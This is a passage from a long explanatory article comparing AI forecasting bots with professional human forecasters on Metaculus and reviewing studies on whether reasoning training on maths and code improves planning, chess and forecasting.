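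Others think the comparison was unfair to the models. A reader commenting on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members. This was a good objection in October 2025, but it no longer applies to xAI's entry, which averages eight forecasts, or to Cassi's, which combines several models. The human benchmark still falls somewhere between an individual forecaster and a proper team.

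Only new forecasts from people can resolve this. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment fears that the results of another single round will also become outdated, and would prefer people and machines to keep forecasting the same questions as news arrives. The forecasting site Metaculus already gives people and bots the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters finished ahead of the best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

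## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI systems

Metaculus runs two kinds of contest between people and bots (forecasting programs built around language models). In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the best bots. The Metaculus Cup is open to any person or bot. By late 2026 the professionals' lead in FutureEval had almost disappeared, and a bot had won the Cup.

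### The peer score

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. This log score is 0 for a forecast of 100% on the right outcome, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The peer score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100:

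$$\text{peer}_i=\frac{100}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\ln p_i-\ln p_j\big)$$

Here n is the number of forecasters, and p_i is the probability that forecaster i gave to the outcome that occurred.

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a house sale will go through, and everyone else says 60%. If it goes through, she gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it falls through, she loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69 points, because she gave that outcome 20% and the others gave it 40%. Her 80% forecast gains points on average only if the true chance of a sale is above about 71%.

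The peer scores on each question add up to zero. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore doesn't lower any forecaster's score relative to the others, and Metaculus doesn't need to estimate separately how hard each question was. But a peer score, like an Elo rating, depends on who else takes part.

The peer score is logarithmic, so it penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If a forecaster raises a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9%, the Brier score worsens only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the peer score drops by 230 points. Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, but a single mistake can still matter. If one team gives 1% to something that happens and the other gives it 50%, the first team loses 391 points. Over 99 questions, that lowers its average by about four points, more than the gap between people and bots in 2026.

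### How a team of bots meets a team of professionals

Metaculus began its bot tournaments in 2024 and launched FutureEval under that name in February 2026, with $175,000 a year in prizes for bot makers (Metaculus, 2026). *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots took part and 297 questions counted toward the results. A new question opened every two hours and closed an hour and a half later. Some questions asked for a yes-or-no probability, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Others asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

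The ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their track records and clear explanations, forecast a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days and couldn't see what the professionals had said. A forecast counted only if it was still standing when the question closed.

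To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals didn't answer and took the top ten. If it had picked the best ten on the shared questions, it would have been selecting bots partly for their luck on those questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

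where each p is the probability that the team gave to the actual outcome.

The professionals and the bots have different advantages. The professionals get more time and can work as a team. The bots can use news from the final hour, whereas a professional who answered on the first day may not have come back to update. Some bot makers also exploited a quirk of numeric questions by submitting forecasts with a sharp spike at every whole number, while people had to draw theirs by clicking on a screen. The spikes raised the bots' scores without reflecting better judgment, so Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions when it found them.

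### From a clear defeat to a near tie

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

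A score of −20 means the bot team typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%.

The bots did not visibly gain on the professionals in the first year, which surprised Metaculus, but the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been 15 points throughout. The professionals didn't compete again until January 2026, so the improvement came sometime in the months before that.

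The interval also narrowed, from about nine points either side in mid-2025 to under four in spring 2026, although both seasons had nearly 100 shared questions. These intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. The two teams had evidently begun to give much more similar forecasts, which one lucky season would produce less easily than it would a better average. The forecasts may have become more similar partly because the questions were easier and everyone agreed on them.

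The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but a more confident forecaster can win most of the questions without being more accurate overall. If the professionals say 95% and the bots say 90%, the professionals gain 5 points on the bots each time the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. If such events happen 93% of the time, the professionals will win 93% of the questions, but the total scores will be about even.

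In the individual ranking for spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson reports that only four did in summer. The ranking uses total points, so bots that skip questions rank lower. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged more points per question than six of the professionals but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots by about 2. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so taking their median probably helped them less.

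These results don't prove that the two sides are equal. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, distinguishing the gap from zero would take about 840 questions, or more than eight seasons. Good Judgment pointed out in July that Metaculus's professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That described the results published by then, which did not include the spring analysis released in September.

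It is also too early to say whether the bots will pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Two near ties in a row are consistent with that prediction, but also with the bots steadily improving and happening to pass the professionals in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, two more years should settle the question.

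### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots enter the Cup as individuals. An AI came eighth in summer 2025, and in spring 2026 an entry from the start-up Preseen came third, behind two people. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, but when it ended on 5 September 2026, AIs were first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

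A Cup season has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. FutureEval's spring scores give a rough idea of how large. The top ten individuals averaged between 20.5 and 25.3 points per question, and after 99 questions each average was still uncertain by at least six points either way. With 50 questions the uncertainty would be about nine points, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place. The Cup's own results also suggest a lot of luck. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were there again partway through the summer, along with two of the AIs. Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to about 40th.

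The number of bots entered also affects how often a bot wins. If all entrants are equally skilled, a bot will win half the time when 20 bots face 20 people, and three times out of four when 60 bots face 20 people. A bot's first place is therefore weak evidence that the best bot is better than the best person, but taking three of the top five places does suggest that several bots were about as good as the leading people.

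The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many answer only a few questions, so a high rank among all entrants can be misleading. A simple bot that Metaculus runs came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, but it also came 33rd of the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

The Cup's scoring also favors forecasters who answer early and update whenever there is news, because it averages each forecast over the whole time a question is open. A bot can update its forecasts at any hour. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in his newsletter Telling the Future that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. He still calls the Cup results exhibition results rather than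 a strict comparison. Metaculus (2026) scheduled the next Cup from 28 August to 1 January 2027, and it has no final result yet.

One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain that size, although outsiders hear less about bots that lost money. The profit isn't a clean measure of accuracy, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours to study each one. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the gain because his AI had already made the easy profits.

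### What more reasoning adds

FutureEval also allows a fairly direct test of whether a model forecasts better when it reasons for longer. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, nearly all with the same simple design. The bot searches for news about the question and gives the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. The bot does this five times and combines the forecasts.

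The table gives the average peer scores of some of these bots, measured only against one another, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Standard setting | Higher reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 (1.33 to 7.79) | 11.32 (7.18 to 15.45) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) |
| GPT-4.1, optimized prompt | 6.84 (3.10 to 10.57) | none |

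For the OpenAI models, the higher setting is high reasoning effort. Claude's label includes "32k", presumably a limit of about 32,000 reasoning tokens, but Metaculus doesn't explain the label. It doesn't explain the standard setting either, which could mean a moderate amount of reasoning or none, so we don't know how much more reasoning the higher setting adds.

The two intervals overlap for all three models that have both settings, though only barely for GPT-5.1. That doesn't rule out a real difference, because both versions answered the same questions and a surprising outcome would usually hurt both. An interval for the difference would be more informative, but Metaculus didn't publish one. It compared eight such pairs in total, and the version with more reasoning won every time. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen by chance once in 256 tries.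 The pairs aren't independent, since one batch of questions that suited long reasoning would have helped all eight, but the result is still good evidence that more reasoning helps.

More reasoning effort doesn't improve forecasts very much. GPT-5.2's gain of 2.15 points is like raising a correct forecast from 60% to 61.3%, and GPT-5.1's much larger gain is like raising it to about 64%. In chess, by contrast, o4-mini's blunders fell by more than half when it went from low to medium effort. The shortage of information that Wang and colleagues found would explain the difference, because all these bots work from one set of search results.

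GPT-4.1 has no reasoning training, yet it scored slightly above GPT-5.2 at the latter's standard setting and about level with o4-mini at high effort (6.61). The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.1 had a special prompt, but such prompts don't reliably help. In the autumn 2025 tournament, GPT-4.1 did worse with an optimized prompt than with the ordinary one. Newer reasoning models weren't clearly better than older ones. For example, o3, from April 2025, scored 8.46, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort.

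### What scaffolds add

Metaculus keeps its own bots simple, so the gap between them and the leading entries roughly measures how much a better scaffold helps. Until mid-2025 it helped little. A simple bot running o1 won the tournament in early 2025, and one running o3 came second of 96 the following season. The best simple bot then came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that scaffolds are still improving, but the big change came in autumn. In spring the best simple bot was still about a tenth of the way down the field, and its rank fell only because there were more entrants.

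The spring scores can't be used to measure the size of the advantage. The leaders' averages of 13 to 19 points are relative to the whole field, while GPT-5.1's 11.32 is relative to Metaculus's other bots. The leaders also had newer models. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, and outside makers could upgrade during the season while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged.

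Autumn 2025 offers a better comparison, because the top five scaffolded bots and one of the simple bots all used GPT-5. The scaffolded bots beat the simple one by 5 to 11 points per question. That is more than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from extra reasoning, and comparable to GPT-5.1's gain. Simple bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so a good scaffold was worth roughly six months to a year of progress in the models. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass the professionals in mid-2027. That date now looks too late, because the projection was based on simple bots, and teams of scaffolded bots were nearly level with the professionals within months.

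The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches at once, takes screenshots of the web page that will be used to resolve the question, and combines repeated forecasts from its models. Nobody has shown which of these steps matters. Metaculus checked 33 features of the bots in its survey and found none with a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. It also ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but got their information in different ways. The best search services performed about equally well, and a bot that did no research was not clearly worse than one using Metaculus's usual news service.

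Adding bots to a team improves its forecasts only up to a point. In summer 2026, a team of the top ten bots was 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. Hobbyists rather than large teams built seven of the top ten bots in spring.

### Conditional and causal questions

Forecasting tournaments such as ForecastBench rarely include the conditional questions that matter most for decisions. One reason is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a researcher needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test of conditional questions.

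Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, as in the earlier example of the second survey. Suppose that 20 of 100 house buyers are worried about the house they are buying, and that 15 of them order a second survey, as do 10 of the other 80. Worried buyers pull out 40% of the time and the others 10%, with or without the survey. Then 7 of the 25 sales with a second survey collapse (28%), as do 9 of the 75 without one (12%). A forecaster who gives those two probabilities is right, but a seller who refuses to allow second surveys won't save any sales.

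To find the effect of the survey, the forecaster has to compare similar buyers and then average over the usual mix of buyers:

$$P(\text{collapse}\mid \text{make } x \text{ happen})=\sum_z P(\text{collapse}\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

where x is whether there is a survey and z is whether the buyer is worried. This gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% in both cases, so the survey makes no difference. The method works only if z includes everything that affects both the decision and the result. With ten yes-or-no factors there are 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is hopeless for a person and merely expensive for an AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

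### Long horizons and rare events

Cup questions last at most about four months, and all of FutureEval's spring questions resolved by May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published opinions, and nobody can score them until 2040.

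Forecasts of rare events are hard to test for a different reason. In a short tournament, people and bots that underestimate these events will usually score better than those that get the probabilities right. Suppose 50 possible disasters each have an independent 1% chance of happening this year. One forecaster correctly gives each of them 1%, and a careless one gives each 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that none happens, in which case the careless forecaster finishes about 45 points ahead on the log score. Over enough seasons, though, the careless forecaster would fall far behind.

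According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts don't see this as a special weakness, because AI's abilities tend to improve together, so many of the misses may amount to a single mistake. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before and adjusts only slightly, fails in a field that changes this fast. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling a bot to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because the bot then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

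## Whether training on mathematics and code caused the gains

Language models got better at planning, chess and forecasting between 2024 and 2026, while developers were training them to reason at length about maths and code. The timing can't show that this training caused the gains, because nearly everything else about the models changed too. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many competition planning problems as GPT-4.1, but outsiders don't know all the ways those two models differ. The generality premise holds only if practice at maths and code *alone* improves the other skills.

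At least five explanations could account for the gains, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Transfer from maths and code | Train copies of one model on maths, on something else, and not at all, then test all of them on planning |
| Larger models and more data | Give models of several sizes the same training and the same tests |
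| Direct training on plans, games or forecasts | Publish all the training data, or test on newly invented domains and games |
| Better instruction-following | Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones |
| Longer answers | Test one model with several token limits, and different models with the same limit |

Several of these causes can work together. For example, a longer answer helps only a model that can use it, and reasoning training may teach the model to do so. Metaculus's comparisons of reasoning effort kept the model fixed, so they are evidence about longer answers but not about transfer.

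### A model trained only on maths

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one in the table's first row. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems.

One copy learned by reinforcement learning. It made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The other two learned by imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved the problems, the researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and the two copies learned to reproduce them. One copy's solutions included long reasoning because Qwen3-32B wrote them with its thinking mode on, while the other's were written with thinking off but may still have contained some working.

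| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
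| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on maths generalizes well, while imitation makes models forget other skills. The rows for programming and instructions support this conclusion. In one example, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote a resignation email when asked, while an imitation-trained model spent about 3,000 tokens repeatedly discussing what the request meant.

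The paper gives the reinforcement-learning copy an average of 60.0 on its four "other reasoning" tests (planning, science, programming and healthcare), but the copy's four printed scores average 51.0. Using 51.0 reduces its lead over the better imitation copy from nearly 15 points to under six.

### How much of the planning gain is answer format?

The planning row is weaker evidence for the generality premise than it looks. A model that practised only maths went from 10.7 to 65.4, but the copy that imitated solutions written with thinking off reached 69.3 despite barely improving at maths. If better mathematical reasoning had produced the planning gain, the copy with the large maths gain should have scored much higher than the other.

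The starting score of 10.7% is also suspiciously low. Kokel and colleagues, who created ACPBench, point out that guessing would score 25%, because its multiple-choice questions have four options. The most likely reason for the low score is that the grading program often couldn't find an answer in the model's output. A model that has only learned to continue text may carry on with the question or never name an option. If a model's choices are right 65% of the time but the program can read only one in six of them, the model will score about 11%. Huan and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable.

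Other scores fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an older model half the size, scored 26.8 on the same tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3 and rose to 15.4 after reinforcement learning on maths. Kokel and colleagues gave a model listed under the same name two worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and it scored 41.5. The two examples seem to have raised its score more than the training did.

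*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much answer format can affect scores even in maths. It describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to false theorems and then tested on ordinary maths problems. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%. On the school problems of GSM8K, where the model already wrote its answers in the right form, its score rose only from 83% to 88%. The paper treats this smaller rise as the clean measure of better reasoning, although a model that starts at 83% also has less room to improve.

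Most of the 55-point rise in planning could therefore come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. We can't be sure how much, because the copy trained with thinking off learned from a stronger model and may have learned more than the answer format. Researchers could test this easily by giving the untrained model a few worked examples, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D, and seeing how much of the gap remains.

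### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues divide the gain outside maths by the gain in maths. For a group of tests g, the average relative gain is

$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

where B_g is the set of tests in the group and R_b is a model's score on test b. The **Transferability Index** for other reasoning is then

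$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

If maths scores rose, a positive index means that scores outside maths rose too. An index of 50 means that their relative gain was half as large as the gain in maths.

The gains are relative, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the result. A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a 511% gain, while a rise from 42.6 to 57.7 in science counts as 35%. For the reinforcement-learning copy, 87% of the total gain in other reasoning comes from the planning questions, which have the most doubtful starting score. Removing them lowers its index from about 84 to 15, so most of the apparent transfer depends on that one test.

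The index also becomes very large when the maths gain is small. The copy trained with thinking off has an index of 741.5, by far the highest of the three, mainly because its maths gain was so small.

Two of the printed values don't follow from the formula. The paper gives 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 68.6 for the copy trained by imitation with thinking on, but applying the formula to the scores in its table gives 83.9 and 85.7, which reverses their order. The printed 68.6 may be a transcription error, since it is also that copy's planning score. Without the planning questions, the indexes are 15 for reinforcement learning, about zero for imitation with thinking on, and −25 for imitation with thinking off. The methods rank in the same order as in the paper, but the transfer is modest.

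### The same model with and without reasoning training

A fairer test starts from a model that already answers questions properly. Huan and colleagues also tested openly available models, seven of which began as ordinary assistants and were then fine-tuned on long written reasoning.

| Starting model | Version with reasoning training | 2024 AIME (maths) | ACPBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | S1.1-7B | 12.0 → 23.3 | 57.5 → 36.7 |
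| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-7B | 12.0 → 56.3 | 57.5 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | 12.0 → 67.8 | 57.5 → 57.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B Reasoning | 8.3 → 63.7 | 62.9 → 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | S1.1-32B | 16.7 → 59.0 | 72.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO-32B | 16.7 → 56.7 | 72.1 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-32B | 16.7 → 76.3 | 72.1 → 83.2 |

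The median gain is 44 points in maths and 3.5 in planning. The most striking case is OpenThinker3-7B, whose maths score rose by 56 points while its planning score didn't change. But all seven models learned by imitation, which Huan and colleagues found to be the worse method for keeping other skills.

Their tables include no ordinary assistant that was turned into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The five other pairs trained with checked maths answers all start from raw pretrained models, so format affects their scores too. These pairs do suggest that model size matters. After such training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 28.2, 35.4 and 60.4 on planning, and DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 86.1. DAPO used a different training recipe, so size may not explain all of the last increase.

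DAPO is probably the study's best evidence of real transfer. It scored 14 points higher than the ordinary assistant version of the same pretrained model (72.1), which had presumably learned to answer multiple-choice questions. At 7 billion parameters, however, the maths-trained model scored 22 points lower than the ordinary assistant. The result at 32 billion parameters gives the generality premise some support, but it needs repeating with other models of that size.

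Longer answers also help. The released version of Qwen3-14B, which had much broader training, scored 85.7 with its thinking mode on and 64.3 with it off. But more room to write isn't enough by itself. When Huang and colleagues gave eight models a scratchpad of files, seven did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

All of these scores come from questions about planning, and there is even less evidence for whole plans, games and forecasts. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come from the same pretrained model, but R1 was also trained on logic puzzles, and the output limit in its planning test probably lowered its score. The chess and forecasting contests compare finished products from different companies, which differ in much more than maths training.

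### Can other training do the same job?

Even a clear improvement in planning after training on maths wouldn't show that the maths was responsible, because training on something else might have helped just as much.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran this control for maths and code. Reinforcement learning on maths usually differs from reinforcement learning on conversation in both the prompts and the source of the reward, so they varied the two separately. The runs in the table below all started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts each. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others a reward model, a neural network trained on people's preferences between answers, scored the whole reply without access to the correct answer.

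| Test | Before training | Maths prompts, checked answers | Maths prompts, reward model | Chat prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 |

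Training on chat improved performance on competition maths almost as much as training on maths did, except on the hardest problems. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because people tend to prefer correct, well-reasoned answers, so a good reward model partly rewards them.

They also say that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Maths training with a simple checker produced about 70% of the gain from chat training on Arena-Hard and about 45% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the checker with a reward model added little while the prompts were all maths, so the best results needed both the reward model and open-ended prompts.

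Better formatting can't explain much of the maths gain. After training with checked answers, reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while correct but badly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. The cause of the programming gain is less certain, because there was no such breakdown of programming errors. Before training, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored only 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the 4-billion-parameter model. After training on maths, it scored 87.2. A bigger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at programming, so its first score probably reflects how it formatted its answers.

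Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *RLPR*, using a different method. They removed the maths questions from a reasoning dataset and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, rewarding it according to how probable its reasoning made the reference answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 63.0 to 78.0, compared with 76.3 for a version trained on maths with checked answers. Many of the training questions may still have involved calculation, since they covered several technical subjects.

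These tests covered maths, programming and conversation, so they don't show how chat training would affect planning. But they make it harder to attribute a planning gain to maths training when nobody has trained a second copy of the model on something else for comparison, because the gain might come from any reinforcement learning that rewards good answers.

Training may also transfer only part of a skill. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained one model on a single artificial task and another on a mixture, then gave both maths problems. The single-task model did better on MATH-500, which the paper attributes to its steady mechanical work. The mixed-task model did better on five harder problem sets and was better at choosing an approach. The paper concludes that a preference for structured reasoning transfers, but accurate execution still needs practice in the new field. If the same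 is true of planning, maths training might help a model see that a lift can carry passengers one at a time, but not help it move 470 of them without a mistake.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checked answers teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an open debate.

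The usual way to investigate is to let the model try each problem many times. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 5% to 50% on some problem. With one attempt, the trained model succeeds ten times as often. With 64 attempts, the untrained model succeeds at least once 96% of the time, so training made an existing ability more reliable. If the untrained model still fails after thousands of attempts and the trained one succeeds, it is more accurate to say that training added a new ability.

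Yin and colleagues ran this test on 90 AIME problems with up to 32 attempts each. The three trained models scored higher than the untrained one at every number of attempts. This is evidence of better reasoning, as they argue, but 32 attempts are too few to settle the dispute. If the untrained model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, compared with 92% within 256.

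Two other results suggest that the training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. In one, Yin and colleagues found that training on 1,000 chat prompts without reference answers raised a model's MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, well over half of the gain from 5,000 prompts. Such prompts are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

The other comes from Huan and colleagues, who checked how the untrained model would have ranked each token in the trained copies' answers. On one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens in the reinforcement-learning copy's solution had changed rank, compared with 390 in the much longer solution from an imitation copy. The changed tokens included "Now" and "define". Small changes can still matter a lot, because a single "but" can send a solution in another direction.

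This affects what a planning gain would mean for the early argument. If maths practice builds a skill that also produces good plans, Yudkowsky's picture of a common core looks right. If it only encourages a habit, such as checking one's work, the model must have learned how to plan in pretraining, from an enormous range of text. A common core might still exist, but maths practice would not have created it.

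The test would be more informative on whole plans than on ACPBench, because a model is unlikely to guess a valid 20-step plan. A model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so repeated attempts on ACPBench reveal little about its ability.

### Training directly on forecasts

Developers can also reward a model directly for good forecasts, so they don't have to rely on transfer from maths. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier approaches that used yes-or-no questions. Halawi and colleagues trained a model to imitate reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the market's, and Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward. Yes-or-no questions make noisy training material, because bad reasoning still gets the right answer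 about half the time.

Chandak and colleagues therefore had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They removed questions that gave away their own answers. A model trained without this step got worse at forecasting.

The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. Their version of the Brier score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so here higher is better. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average score is

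$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p². On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, an honest guess earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. Adding one point for every right answer raises the average reward for the guess to 0.11 and leaves the best value of q unchanged. With this change, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

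They applied this to Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 new questions about May to August 2025, the resulting model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. Its long-term forecasts also contradicted one another less. The test used past events, but the system could read only archived news from at least a month before each question's resolution date, which makes it less likely that answers leaked.

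The result for Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence about the role of maths. According to Chandak and colleagues, that model had no earlier reinforcement learning, yet its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, surpassing the far larger Qwen3-235B. So a model evidently doesn't need reinforcement learning on maths first to benefit from practice at forecasting. Some of the 25 points may again come from learning how to answer, for instance by naming somebody instead of declining to guess.

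The trained model's stated confidence became more accurate on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involves forecasting. But training only on the short-answer questions did not improve its performance on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. If training on one form of forecasting question doesn't help with another, it would be surprising if training on algebra helped much with either.

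### Training directly on planning and games

Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned a small IBM model, Granite 8B, on the types of question used in ACPBench. Its multiple-choice score rose from about 20% to 93% in the eight domains used in training, and from 17% to 71% in five domains that were not. Both starting scores are below chance, so some of the gain came from learning the answer format.

They then asked it for complete plans. Its score rose from 24 to 44 on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems but only from 14 to 15 on Logistics, although Logistics was one of the eight practice domains. A model can evidently become very good at answering questions about actions and goals and remain poor at putting actions in order. This is another reason to be cautious about the maths-only experiment, which tested planning with the same kind of question.

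Training directly on chess also greatly improved Qwen3-8B's play. The researchers who trained it reported gains outside chess too, but other work on games has found less transfer.

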